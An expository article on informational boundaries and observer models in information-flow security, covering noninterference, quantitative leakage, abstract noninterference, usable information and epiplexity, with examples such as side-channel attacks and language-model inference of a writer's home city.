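# Informational boundaries and observers more capable than the one assumed

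## What is an informational boundary, and where is the observer in its definition?

An informational boundary is a rule or mechanism meant to stop someone from learning a secret from what a system, person or organisation releases. An operating system keeps one between its users' accounts. A statistical office keeps one between the census forms and the tables it publishes, and a writer with a pseudonym keeps one between their text and their real name. Computer scientists have worked on the formal theory since the 1970s, mostly under the name "information flow". Anyone who claims that a boundary holds needs a certificate, such as a proof or a record of failed attacks, and that certificate rests on assumptions about the observer.

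A login program stores a password, checks each login attempt against it, and prints "accepted" or "rejected". The password is the secret. The printed message is the release, meaning whatever crosses the boundary and others could see. Anyone who sees the message and tries to work out the password is an observer. The observer's method of turning messages into guesses about the password is a predictor, whether it runs on paper or in a neural network.

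A program that checks passwords leaks information by design. If an attacker guesses "A" and reads "rejected", the attacker knows that the password is not A. A program that prints "request received" after every guess does not reveal this. The standard definition that separates the two programs is noninterference, from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). The paper models a computer as a machine with users, commands, states and outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does "has no effect on what the second group ...". This holds if, for every sequence of commands, removing the first group's commands does not change what the second group sees.

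For a single program P with a secret input h and a public input l, the condition takes a shorter form, which Mastroeni (2013), in *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security*, states for deterministic programs. For every public input l and all secret inputs h1 and h2,

observed part of P(h1, l) = observed part of P(h2, l).

The password checker fails because the two messages differ when the guess l is A, the password h1 is A, and the password h2 is B. The program with the constant message passes.

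### The words "observed part"

Applying this condition requires first deciding what counts as observed. In Goguen and Meseguer's machine, a function called "out" specifies the output each user sees in each state. They assume that this function covers everything the system gives its users. Users can presumably also learn things outside the system, but they do not try to describe this side information. They also set aside the logical or statistical inference of forbidden information from permitted information. The paper that founded this line of work therefore left out both side information and inference, which are what a more capable observer brings.

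The choice is even plainer in Mastroeni's version, where the analyst sets the policy by sorting the program's variables into internal and observable ones. One of her example programs multiplies the absolute value of a public number x by the sign of a secret number y and stores the result in x. If neither number is zero, an observer who reads the result learns whether y is positive, but one who can read only its absolute value learns nothing about y. The same program is therefore insecure against the first observer and secure against the second.

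### Four assumptions about an observer

An observer model is the full set of such assumptions behind a certificate. It has four parts, and it is easy to specify one carefully and the rest by habit.

Noninterference makes one part of the observer explicit, namely the interface, or what the observer sees. Mastroeni describes a short program that writes a fact about a secret number into a visible variable and later overwrites it with a constant. Someone who reads only the final values finds no trace of the secret, but someone who reads the variable midway finds 0 if the secret number is 2 and 1 if it is 3. The interface can also include time. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) analyzes a password checker with a timing leak that a proof about the printed message alone would miss. An attacker with a clock learns the first bit of an n-bit password,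 which doubles the chance of guessing the whole password in one try from 1 in 2^n to 1 in 2^(n−1).

Then there is what the observer can compute. A public key in the RSA encryption system contains the product of two large prime numbers, and that product fixes both primes. With unlimited computing time an observer could derive the private key from the public one. An observer who cannot factor numbers of that size holds the same release and can do nothing with it. (Usable information, a measure that counts only what a stated family of predictors can extract, is one attempt to put a number on this difference.)

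The observer's prior knowledge matters just as much. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider imagine a password that is A, B or C, and an attacker whom a usually reliable informant has told that it is A. If the attacker tries A, they learn little from "accepted" but are very surprised by "rejected". An attacker without an informant would learn a moderate amount either way.

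The last element is what the observer wants, which researchers write as a gain function, a score between 0 and 1 for each possible guess given each possible truth. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) lists several, including one that rewards only the exact secret, others that reward a partly right guess, and one that allows k tries. A thief with a stolen bank card and three attempts at a random four-digit PIN is three times as likely to guess it as a thief with one attempt. Noninterference ignores the observer's goal. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) objects that it fails as soon as the observer can detect any secret activity, whatever use the information might have. This makes it too strict for a password checker, which has to leak a little to be useful and so needs a theory that measures how much is leaked.

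### Counting what a release gives away

The observer's probabilities for the secret before the release are the prior, and the probabilities afterwards are the posterior. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible secret by the probability of the release if that secret were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose again that the password is A, B or C and that the observer tries A. The table compares an observer who has no idea which password is correct with Clarkson and colleagues' tipped-off attacker. Uncertainty here is Shannon entropy, the negative of the sum of p·log2(p) over the possible secrets, where p is the probability of each secret. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

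| | No idea | Tipped off |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for A, B, C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Posterior after "rejected" | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Uncertainty before | 1.58 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Uncertainty after "rejected" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average reduction over both messages | 0.92 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Chance of a right guess, before and after (average) | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.98, 0.99 |

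The average reduction is the mutual information between the secret and the release. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent, so a program that satisfies noninterference gives zero for every prior, as long as the public input carries no information about the secret. For the checker, it is 0.92 bits in one column and 0.14 bits in the other, although the program is the same in both.

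An average can also mislead, because different outputs can reveal different amounts. For the observer with no idea, "accepted" removes all 1.58 bits of uncertainty, while "rejected" removes only 0.58. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes the general point that mutual information suits an engineer who will use a channel many times, but an attacker often gets only one or a few outputs.

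In the tipped-off column, the attacker's uncertainty rises from 0.16 bits to 1 bit after "rejected". Measured by the reduction in uncertainty, the attacker has lost information, even though they have just learned that their belief was false. Clarkson and colleagues instead measure how far the belief lies from the truth. If the password is really C, the attacker gave C a probability of 0.01 before the rejection and 0.5 after it, so the distance shrinks from 6.64 bits to 1 bit, a gain of 5.64 bits.

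The problem persists, and Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, trace it to using the same belief both to guide the observer's guesses and to measure their success. In their example, a company adds random noise to its answer to a yes-or-no health query, then adds a second layer of noise for safety. In one possible run, the true answer is no, the first layer changes it to yes, and the second changes it back. The calculated chance of a right guess falls from 2/3 to 5/9, yet an attacker who sees the first layer's output guesses wrong and an attacker who sees the second's guesses right. Their solution separates the observer's belief from a baseline, which is the best available account of the truth. The extra noise still cannot help an attacker on average over all runs, but that average does not guarantee the same for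 the run that actually happened.

This arithmetic also assumes an observer who can do it. The standard attacker in this literature knows how the system works and updates perfectly by Bayes' theorem. Anyone can do that for a three-letter password. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, notes that the exact calculation is rarely feasible for problems of realistic size, and that one common substitute is to search a chosen family of simpler distributions for the closest match. An observer with a richer family or a better search can make better predictions from the same release.

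Suppose the computer copies each message from the password checker into a log file. Someone could learn about the password from the log, but someone who has already read the message would learn nothing new. The log and the password are conditionally independent given the message, which means that once the message is known, learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. Conditional mutual information measures the departure from conditional independence in bits, and it is zero when the independence is exact.

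### Boundaries around agents

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they decide, has its own definition of a boundary, which uses the same quantity. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch divides the complete state of the world into four pieces: the viscera V (the inside of a living system), an active boundary A that the inside mainly controls, a passive boundary P that the outside mainly controls, and the environment E. For a person, A is roughly action and P is roughly perception. The boundary is a "directed Markov blanket": A and P together approximately screen off the inside from the outside, with separate channels for outward and inward influence. For a living system, Critch also requires that the boundary and the viscera together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

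Leaks in the screen are conditional mutual information. With a prime for the state one moment later and I for mutual information, they are

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E),

which the analyst then averages over time, or takes at their maximum. Infiltration is what the environment reveals about the system's next inner state and action, beyond what its present inner state, action and perception already reveal. Exfiltration is the same thing outward: what the inside reveals about the next state of the surroundings once the present action, perception and surroundings are known. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

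Exfiltration measures only the information that gets out by some route other than the official channel. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* glosses it as privacy and the absence of mind-reading, which is more than the formula supports. A letter, for example, is an action, so it belongs to A, which the measure takes as given. If a reader works out the writer's home city from the letter's phrasing, exfiltration stays at zero, because the reader's knowledge follows from the letter and what the reader knew before. The measure therefore leaves out whatever a skilled predictor infers from the official channel, including the personal traits that AI systems deduce from ordinary text.

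People want such boundaries because they might serve as safety specifications for AI. Critch lists eight problems that a good definition should help with, including containment (confining an AI system to specified output channels) and corrigibility (building a system that cooperates when its makers correct it). He argues that respect for boundaries is a less arbitrary preference than most, because mutual information and causation mean much the same to everyone, so very different parties could agree on a rule written in those terms. He labels this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem in it. The researcher who writes as davidad has a more practical aim. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Chris Lakin, he says he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. *«Boundaries/Membranes»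 and AI safety compilation* includes his statements that defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings is a far less ambitious target than "human values", and that a boundary could be a core property used to formally check an AI's policies.

In the dialogue, Lakin replies with the suggestion that other agents are sovereign from an observer's point of view only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. If the observer had a detailed brain scan and could simulate it, the abstraction would no longer hold. Critch's exfiltration formula would give a positive value during the scan. Afterwards, E would contain an accurate copy of V, and because the formula conditions on E, its value would return to zero.

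A separate objection is that a Markov blanket depends on the choice of variables. In a diagram whose arrows stand for direct influence, the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Bruineberg and colleagues draw such a diagram for the knee-jerk reflex, where a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain both act on neurons in the spine. If the brain's command is the inside, its blanket includes the hammer, which is not part of the patient. If the diagram also includes the stretched tendon as a variable between the hammer and the spine, the hammer is no longer in the blanket. So the blanket cannot show where the patient ends, because the modeller has to pick the inside first, and then the level of detail.

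The objection is aimed at Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of life and mind in which blankets are often treated as real borders in nature. It applies only partly to Critch, because his variables describe the whole world in full detail, so in principle there is no finer diagram to switch to. Someone must still decide which features make up V and which make up E, however. The objection applies in full once anyone computes a leak for an actual person or machine, because they will use a coarse model with a handful of variables.

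In each of these definitions, a modeller has fixed at least what lies on the observer's side of the boundary, and often much more. The thesis to test is that people only ever certify a boundary against a modelled observer. A guarantee that held for every choice of all four parts of the observer model would refute this thesis. A guarantee that fixed three parts and held for any amount of computing power would not refute it, but would still hold against any predictor built later.

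## Does a proof of noninterference still hold against a smarter observer?

The proof still holds if "smarter" means better at calculating. When a program satisfies noninterference, its observers see the same thing whatever the secret is, and no amount of computing power will find a difference between two identical messages. But an observer can still learn about the secret by seeing something the analyst left out of the model, or if the material the analyst labelled public already gives information about it.

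### Why computing power makes no difference

Write H for the secret input, L for the public input and O for the release. In a deterministic program, noninterference means that the public input alone fixes the release, so there is some function c with O = c(L). Take an observer who knows that L = l and then sees the release o = c(l). By Bayes' theorem, their probability for a possible secret h becomes

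P(h | l, o) = P(h | l) · P(o | l, h) / P(o | l).

Both P(o | l, h) and P(o | l) equal 1, because l determines the output o. They cancel, so the posterior P(h | l, o) equals the prior P(h | l).

The same argument works for predictors. Let g be any method that turns the release, the public input and some coin tosses r of the observer's own into a guess about the secret. The guess is g(c(l), l, r), which does not depend on h. Someone who knew l but never saw the release could in principle have made the same guess, with the same chance of being right. This holds even if g is slow or no computer could run it. Mastroeni's doctoral thesis, *Abstract Non-Interference* (2005), states explicitly that the attacker in the standard definition is an arbitrary function, computable or not. Her later survey of the field repeats that the definition puts no limit on the attacker's power.

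The proof also covers two more parts of the observer model, the prior and the gain function. It holds for every prior, so a tip from an informant changes the observer's starting beliefs but not what the release adds. And because the release leaves all of the observer's probabilities unchanged, it can't improve the expected score under any gain function. Of the model's four parts, the interface is the only one the analyst still has to get right.

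For programs that use randomness, Mastroeni suggests in the survey that the analyst compare the sets of possible outputs, but this is too weak for the proof above. Suppose a program prints a secret bit correctly 99 times out of 100 and flips it the other time. Both outputs are possible for both secrets, so the sets match, but an observer who started at 50% is 99% sure after seeing one output. The proof needs each output to have the same probability under every secret. Then P(o | l, h) equals P(o | l) and the two cancel as before. A program that tosses a fair coin and flips the secret bit on heads before printing it meets this condition, because it prints 0 half the time whatever the bit is. The observer's side information matters again, because anyone who saw the coin can undo the flip.

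Few useful programs qualify for a guarantee this strong. A program that encrypts a long message with a short key and publishes the result fails the test, because the possible ciphertexts differ from message to message and an unlimited observer could try every key. Mastroeni's thesis describes a looser definition that another researcher proposed for this reason. It considers only attackers limited to probabilistic polynomial time, which means roughly that they may make random choices and that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such attackers are more realistic, and programs that use encryption can meet the definition, but the certificate then depends again on an assumption about the attacker's computing power.

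### The proof covers only the interface in the model

Mastroeni also writes that the standard definition puts no *observational* restriction on attackers. Later in the survey, she more precisely calls the standard observer "the most powerful one for the chosen concrete semantics". The semantics is the mathematical description of what the program does, so if it leaves out time, the observer can't measure time.

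Programmers write cryptographic code in a "constant-time" style, in which neither the choice of the next instruction nor the memory addresses depend on a secret key, because both affect running time. Under the formal definition in *Serberus* (2023), a program is constant-time if no observation in any *sequential* trace is secret. A sequential trace is a run that executes the instructions in the order the program prescribes. Real processors run ahead of that order. They predict which way a branch will go, execute the instructions on that path, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. One example in *Serberus* is the line "if (0) x = A[secret]", which looks up a table entry at a secret position only if zero counts as true, so no sequential trace reaches the lookup. A processor that mispredicts the branch performs the lookup anyway, which changes the data in its fast memory in a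 way another program can detect. Attacks of this kind are called Spectre. The proofs that such code is constant-time are still correct, but they cover only sequential traces, so they don't rule out these attacks.

Researchers responded by widening the interface. *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era* (2019) defines a stricter property, speculative constant-time, which assumes that the attacker controls the processor's guesses. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) comes with machine-checked proofs that particular programs have this property. The old model also left out changes in clock frequency. Modern processors adjust their frequency to their power consumption, which depends on the data, and Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues used this in *Hertzbleed* to extract a full key over a network from correctly written constant-time code. According to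 the researchers' page, *Hertzbleed Attack*, neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix this in the processor.

So a more capable observer does matter, because its intelligence helps it discover that the system releases something else as well. It still can't learn anything from a release that carries no information.

### The proof also depends on what counts as public

The other weak point lies in the labels. The proof compares the observer's beliefs before and after the release, and in both cases the observer already knows the public input. In information terms, noninterference makes the *conditional* mutual information I(H ; O | L) zero. What someone could learn in total, from the public input and the release together, is

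I(H ; O, L) = I(H ; L) + I(H ; O | L).

Noninterference makes the second term zero. The first term is the information the public input alone carries about the secret, and no proof about the program can change it. This term is also zero if H and L are independent, in which case the observer learns nothing about the secret, but it can be nearly all the information in the secret if they are strongly correlated.

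Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give an example that fits this exactly. They imagine someone on a pseudonymous forum such as Reddit who complains about a nasty intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The writer does not mean to say where they live. Staab and colleagues gave the comment to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which answered Melbourne and explained that drivers use this manoeuvre particularly there. (In a hook turn, the driver turns right from the left-hand side of the road.)

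Now suppose the forum's software takes two inputs, an account record containing the writer's secret home city and the public comment. The software publishes the comment unchanged. Editing the city in the account record doesn't change the published text, so the program satisfies noninterference. I(H ; O | L) is zero, because a person who has already read the comment learns nothing from a second copy of it. But I(H ; O) equals I(H ; L), which is not zero, because people in Melbourne write about hook turns more often than other people do.

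Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the forum's comments about commuting come from Melbourne, and that one in a thousand of those mentions a hook turn, compared with one in a million of the rest. Comments from Melbourne that mention a hook turn then make up 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 of the total, and those from elsewhere make up 0.98 × 0.000001, or about 0.000001. A reader who knows these rates and sees the phrase in a comment can raise the probability that it came from Melbourne from 2% to about 95%.

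The proof misses this because it compares two runs of the program with different cities and *the same comment*. If the writer had lived in Oslo, they would have written a different comment, so in reality the secret does affect the release. The proof covers only the path from the account record to the screen. The city had already shaped the comment through the writer's daily life, so the input marked public contained information about the city before the program started.

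A better predictor can infer more about the secret from the public input L, and the proof doesn't cover that inference. The prior in the proof, P(h | l), is the probability of the secret given the public input, for someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion from that input. Most readers of the comment have drawn none. A reader who has never heard of hook turns and one who knows Melbourne's traffic rules see the same text but have very different beliefs about the writer. In their formal setup, Staab and colleagues allow the attacker to add only a fixed template to the comment, which rules out material such as database search results. The link between the phrase and the city therefore had to come from the model itself.

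Noninterference ignores limits on an observer's computing power, so it offers no protection against a program that makes up for them. Suppose the forum's software sends each comment to GPT-4 and prints the model's guess about the writer's home city underneath. This program never reads the account record, so it satisfies noninterference even when it prints "Melbourne". A program that factors a public RSA key and prints the two primes also satisfies it. An observer with unlimited computing power could have factored the key without help, so by the definition they learn nothing new, but for anyone else the program has done the hard part of the attack.

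Labelling the comment as secret, the obvious repair, would make the forum software fail the test, along with any other program that publishes comments, even though the forum's users want their comments published. A finer policy would protect only the comments that reveal a city, but Mastroeni's framework labels whole variables, so it would treat all comments alike. Even if labels could depend on content, someone would still have to decide which comments reveal a city, and to do that reliably they would have to be as good at guessing cities as the best observer they are worried about. An analyst in 2015 who marked the hook-turn comment as harmless was predicting that readers could not infer a city from it. Attribute inference, the deduction of personal traits from material that does not state them, shows that this prediction was wrong, but the proof about the program is still valid.

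### Making the observer a parameter

So far the observer has received the whole release and could do anything with it. *Abstract Non-Interference* (Giacobazzi and Mastroeni, 2004) instead writes the observer's limits into the definition, describing an observer by which outputs it can tell apart. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni wanted a weaker condition that more programs could meet.

Let ρ be a function that takes an output and returns what the observer sees of it. For an observer who sees only whether a number is odd or even, ρ(7) is "odd" and ρ(24) is "even". If this observer knows the public input exactly, a program P is secure against them when, for every public input l and all secrets h1 and h2,

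ρ(P(h1, l)) = ρ(P(h2, l)).

If ρ returns the output itself, this is ordinary noninterference. The full definition has two more parameters. One, η, is what the observer sees of the public input, and the other, φ, is the aspect of the secret that has to stay hidden. The condition becomes

ρ(P(φ(h1), η(l))) = ρ(P(φ(h2), η(l))).

Here η(l) is the set of public inputs that look the same as l to the observer, and φ(h1) is the set of secrets that share the relevant property with h1. The analyst runs the program on every combination of these inputs and secrets and asks what the observer could say about the outputs as a group.

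Running the program on sets of inputs instead of single inputs avoids false alarms. For example, the program l := l + 2, from Mastroeni's thesis, contains no secret. An observer who sees the sign of the input and the parity of the output (whether it is odd or even) gets "positive, even" when l is 2 and "positive, odd" when l is 3. Comparing these single runs would report a leak, because the outputs differ even though the inputs look the same to the observer. Mastroeni calls this a deceptive flow, because the difference comes from the public number. When the program runs on all positive numbers at once, the outputs include both odd and even numbers, so the parity is "don't know" whatever the secret.

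Her main example is the program

l := 2·l·h²,

where l is public and h is secret. The result is always even because of the factor 2, so an observer of parity learns nothing and the program is secure against them. An observer who sees the value is much better off. If l is 3 and the result is 24, they divide 24 by 6, get h² = 4, and know that the secret is 2 or −2. Only its sign is still hidden, since squaring removes it.

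Without the factor 2, the parity observer also learns something. If l is 1, the program l := l·h² gives 4 when h is 2 and 9 when h is 3, so the output has the same parity as the secret. The program still protects the sign of h against this observer, and φ can express that protection. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni's method can also start from a fixed observer and calculate the most that observer can learn. For this program, the parity observer can learn only the parity of h.

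### The strongest observer a program tolerates

An analyst can also start from the program and ask how much an observer may see before anything leaks. Hunt and Mastroeni (2005), in *The PER Model of Abstract Non-Interference*, give the simplest construction. For each public input, the analyst groups all the outputs that the program could produce as the secret varies. A harmless observer must not be able to tell outputs in the same group apart. The analyst then merges groups that share an output until no groups overlap. The strongest harmless observer sees only which merged group the output belongs to. Anyone who sees more can tell apart two outputs in some merged group, and must therefore be able to tell apart two outputs in one of the original groups, which differ only because of the secret.

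Another program from Mastroeni's thesis shows why the merging matters. It doubles a public whole number if the secret is not zero, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The input 1 can give 1 or 2, the input 2 can give 2 or 4, and the input 4 can give 4 or 8. A harmless observer must therefore be unable to tell 1 from 2, 2 from 4, or 4 from 8, so all the powers of 2 end up in one class, even though no single input can give both 1 and 8. The numbers 3, 6, 12 and so on form another class. The strongest harmless observer can see the largest odd factor of the output, but not how many times 2 divides it.

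The same procedure works for l := 2·l·h². Assume first that the secret h is never zero. The outputs are then 6, 24, 54, 96 and so on for l = 3, and 24, 96, 216 and so on for l = 12. These collections overlap, so they merge. Halving any of their members and dividing the result by its largest square factor gives 3. For example, half of 24 is 12, and dividing 12 by 4 gives 3. The table shows what three observers see when l is 3.

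| Secret h | Observer of the value | Strongest harmless observer | Observer of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | 6 | 3 | even |
| 2 or −2 | 24 | 3 | even |
| 3 or −3 | 54 | 3 | even |
| 5 or −5 | 150 | 3 | even |

The strongest harmless observer sees far more than parity, and all of it is information about the public number.

If the secret can also be zero, every public input can give the output 0, so all the collections overlap there and merge into a single class that contains every even number. Because the program never produces an odd number, the strongest observer it is secure against sees the same thing every time, and so does the observer of parity. The textbook case of security against a weak observer is therefore security against someone who sees nothing that varies. Adding one possible secret was enough to replace the more discerning observer in the table with this one, so a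 certificate of this kind also depends on a correct list of possible secrets.

The construction is useful because a proof against one observer also holds against every weaker one, who sees only some function of what the first one sees. A single calculation therefore covers many observers. The construction also allows programs to be compared, since one program is safer than another if it tolerates a stronger observer. (Mastroeni's thesis makes this comparison with observers who see the same property of the input and the output.) However, the analyst needs a full description of what the program does for every input. Mastroeni warns that the calculation can require a lot of computation even when the number of possible values is finite, and offers shortcuts that analyze the program piece by piece but yield a weaker observer than necessary. In the survey, eight years later, she still describes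 the approach as far from practical use.

### Nothing makes an observer look only at parity

Smarter observers raise a more basic problem than the computation involved. Someone who receives the number 24 can check its parity, but they can also divide it by 6. The function ρ describes what an observer does with the output. Unless something prevents them from doing anything else with it, relying on a certificate for ρ means assuming that they won't.

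It is reasonable to assume that some observers see only certain properties of a value. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni had in mind attackers that work like static program analysers, which examine a program without running it and track selected properties such as the sign or parity of each variable. A tool that tracks only parity cannot determine a variable's value, but its owner can replace it at any time with one that can. Assuming that the attacker is limited to polynomial time is safer in this respect, because an attacker who cannot factor a large number does not gain that ability just by deciding to.

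The remedy is to have the system apply ρ itself before anything leaves, so that it prints "even" instead of 24. Call this new program Q, where Q(h, l) = ρ(P(h, l)). P is secure against an observer who knows l and sees only ρ of the output exactly when ρ(P(h, l)) does not change with h. This is also the condition for Q to satisfy ordinary noninterference. The proof at the start of this section then applies to Q, and it holds against every predictor, including ones that nobody has built yet. Abstract noninterference can therefore lead to the strong kind of guarantee, as long as the interface enforces the limit. The strongest harmless observer then corresponds to the most detailed output that the system can safely print.

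Publishing only what the assumed observer can see works well for numbers and badly for text. In the Melbourne example, the writer is the program, the home city is the secret input, and the comment is the output. The comment is safe against an observer who looks only for place names, because it contains none. A forum that checks comments for place names in effect certifies them against that observer. But it then publishes the whole comment, including the mention of a hook turn, to readers who can look at anything in it. To enforce the limit, the forum would have to publish only what the weak observer sees, which here is the statement that the comment contains no place names.

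## How can the same data be empty to one predictor and revealing to another?

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn from a release, which can be far more than any real observer learns. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but an analyst who can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a set of predictors, so the same messages can contain many bits for one observer and none for another.

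### How usable information works

Let Y be the secret and X the release. A predictor f turns a release x into a probability for each possible value of Y. It must also give probabilities when it receives no release, a case Xu and colleagues write as ∅. The observer model is a set V of predictors, called the predictive family. V might contain every linear model, for example, or every setting of the weights in one neural network.

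An observer who gave probability p to the value that turns out to be true pays a penalty of −log2(p) bits. That is 0 bits for p = 1, 1 bit for p = 1/2 and about 3.3 bits for p = 1/10. The two V-entropies are the lowest average penalties that predictors in V can reach without the release and with it:

H_V(Y|∅) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log2 f[∅](Y)

H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log2 f[X](Y).

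Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues put one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If any predictor in V can output the probabilities P, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P whatever it receives, including nothing. An observer can then always ignore the release, so I_V is never negative. The condition also makes I_V zero when X and Y are independent, because the observer's predictions from each x are then predictions about something unrelated to x, and it could have made the best of them without the release. If V contains every possible function, the V-entropies become Shannon's entropies and I_V becomes mutual information.

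Computation can increase usable information, but not mutual information. The data processing inequality states that I(t(X) ; Y) ≤ I(X ; Y) for any function t, so processing X cannot add information about Y. Let X be a message under RSA encryption, let t be decryption, and let the observer be limited to a class V of language-processing functions. Xu and colleagues point out that I_V(t(X)→Y) is then greater than I_V(X→Y), which is about zero. Decryption, like the program that factors a public RSA key, does work that the observer could not do. So anyone who publishes a key, a decoder or a way to summarize the data can raise the usable information in a release that is already public.

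Enlarging the family of predictors never raises either of the two entropies, because all the old predictors are still in it, but the difference between them, I_V, can rise or fall. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss and the release states the result, but the observer can only answer "90% heads" or "90% tails". Without the release, the observer is overconfident and has an average loss of 1.737 bits. With it, the loss is 0.152 bits, so I_V is 1.585 bits, more than the one bit in the coin toss. If the observer can also answer "50–50", the loss without the release falls to 1 bit, the loss with it stays the same, and I_V drops to 0.848 bits. For an observer with every possible predictor, I_V rises again to 1 bit. It is therefore safer to compare observers by H_V(Y|X), the uncertainty left after the release, because it never rises as the family grows.

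### Parity: exactly 0 bits or exactly 1

Suppose the release is k fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, with k at least 2. The secret is their parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Without the release, odd and even are equally likely, so the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty.

Take an observer who can only use logistic regression. This method gives each bit a weight, adds the weighted bits to a constant b to get a score s, and turns the score into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the parity is odd. For two bits, the scores are:

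| Bits | Parity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | even | b |
| 11 | even | b + w1 + w2 |
| 01 | odd | b + w2 |
| 10 | odd | b + w1 |

The average score is b + (w1 + w2)/2 in both the even and the odd cases. The two averages are also equal for larger k, because each bit is 1 half the time whether the total is odd or even.

The penalty is a convex function of the score, so its graph never bends downward. By Jensen's inequality, the average penalty over a group of cases is at least the penalty at the group's average score. Since both groups have the same average score, no choice of weights does better than giving every case that one score. The best single score is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50% and a penalty of 1 bit. Zero weights are therefore optimal, both entropies equal 1, and I_V is exactly 0 however much data the observer has.

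A predictor that counts the 1s always gets the parity right, so it extracts the full bit. The original family doesn't need to grow much to do nearly as well. With two bits, the parity equals x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, so logistic regression can get arbitrarily close to 1 bit if the observer adds the product of the bits as a third input. The certificate "I_V is about 0" was true for the original family, but it doesn't limit what the slightly larger family can extract.

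But no predictor helps an observer who can't see one of the k bits, because the other k − 1 bits are independent of the parity.

### Measuring it

With real data nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers train predictors and estimate their penalties from a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this estimate. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and it is looser for richer families of predictors.

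Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used the method to compare machine and human readers of the same text. They collected over six million product listings from the online marketplace Etsy and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini act as a shopping agent selecting products. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to predict these decisions with and without the listing. Listings from after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions than earlier ones, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, they found little or no change.

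They also acknowledge that any such measurement has to assume the trained model is the best in its family. Nobody can guarantee this for a large language model. If the model trains badly on the release, its penalty will be higher than necessary, and the release will look emptier than it is.

### What epiplexity adds

The definition also leaves the choice of V to whoever applies it, and it takes the minimum over all of V's members, including ones that no one could find. If V contains every fast program, one of them has the opponent's private key written into it, so the intercepted messages count as readable even though nobody knows which program that is.

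Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's running time instead of choosing a family by hand, and they count the length of the predictor. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data X (and sample from them) within a time limit T, they select the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log2(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, S_T, and its average penalty is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to them. A private key inside the program now adds to its length. The cost of finding the key is still missing, although Finzi and colleagues mention that one could restrict the programs to those that a given training procedure can reach.

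The new definition allows a much broader certificate than the one for parity. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses, except with negligible success. The string's Shannon entropy is only k bits, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, its time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits and its epiplexity is close to a constant. So the string has almost no learnable structure for any polynomial-time algorithm. The result assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers conjecture.

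Limits on computing time also restrict how an observer can reason. A one-way function is easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Assuming that suitable one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues show that no polynomial-time probability model can both fit such a function in the easy direction and satisfy Bayes' theorem. So no polynomial-time observer can faithfully reproduce the perfect Bayesian attacker assumed in classical leakage measures.

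Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to distinguish data that stays unpredictable to a kind of learner from data that the learner can predict better with more computing power. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that a fixed rule updates according to each cell's state and its two neighbours'. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates from a random start. Under rule 15, the models learned to do this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and epiplexity was high. Anyone who tested a release of data like rule 54's with a small computing budget would underestimate what a larger budget could extract.

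The rule 30 data are unpredictable only to the trained networks, since a few lines of code that apply the rule 48 times give the answer exactly. Finzi and colleagues can't search through all programs, so they estimate both quantities with neural networks. In practice, the measurement still depends on the choice of family.

### Erasing a concept from a representation

A language model turns a text into a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers used in its later calculations. A predictor can often recover traits from these numbers, such as the gender of the person the text describes. Concept erasure edits the representation to prevent this, ideally without losing any other information. It is one of the few areas where engineers can prove that no predictor in a specified family can recover the trait.

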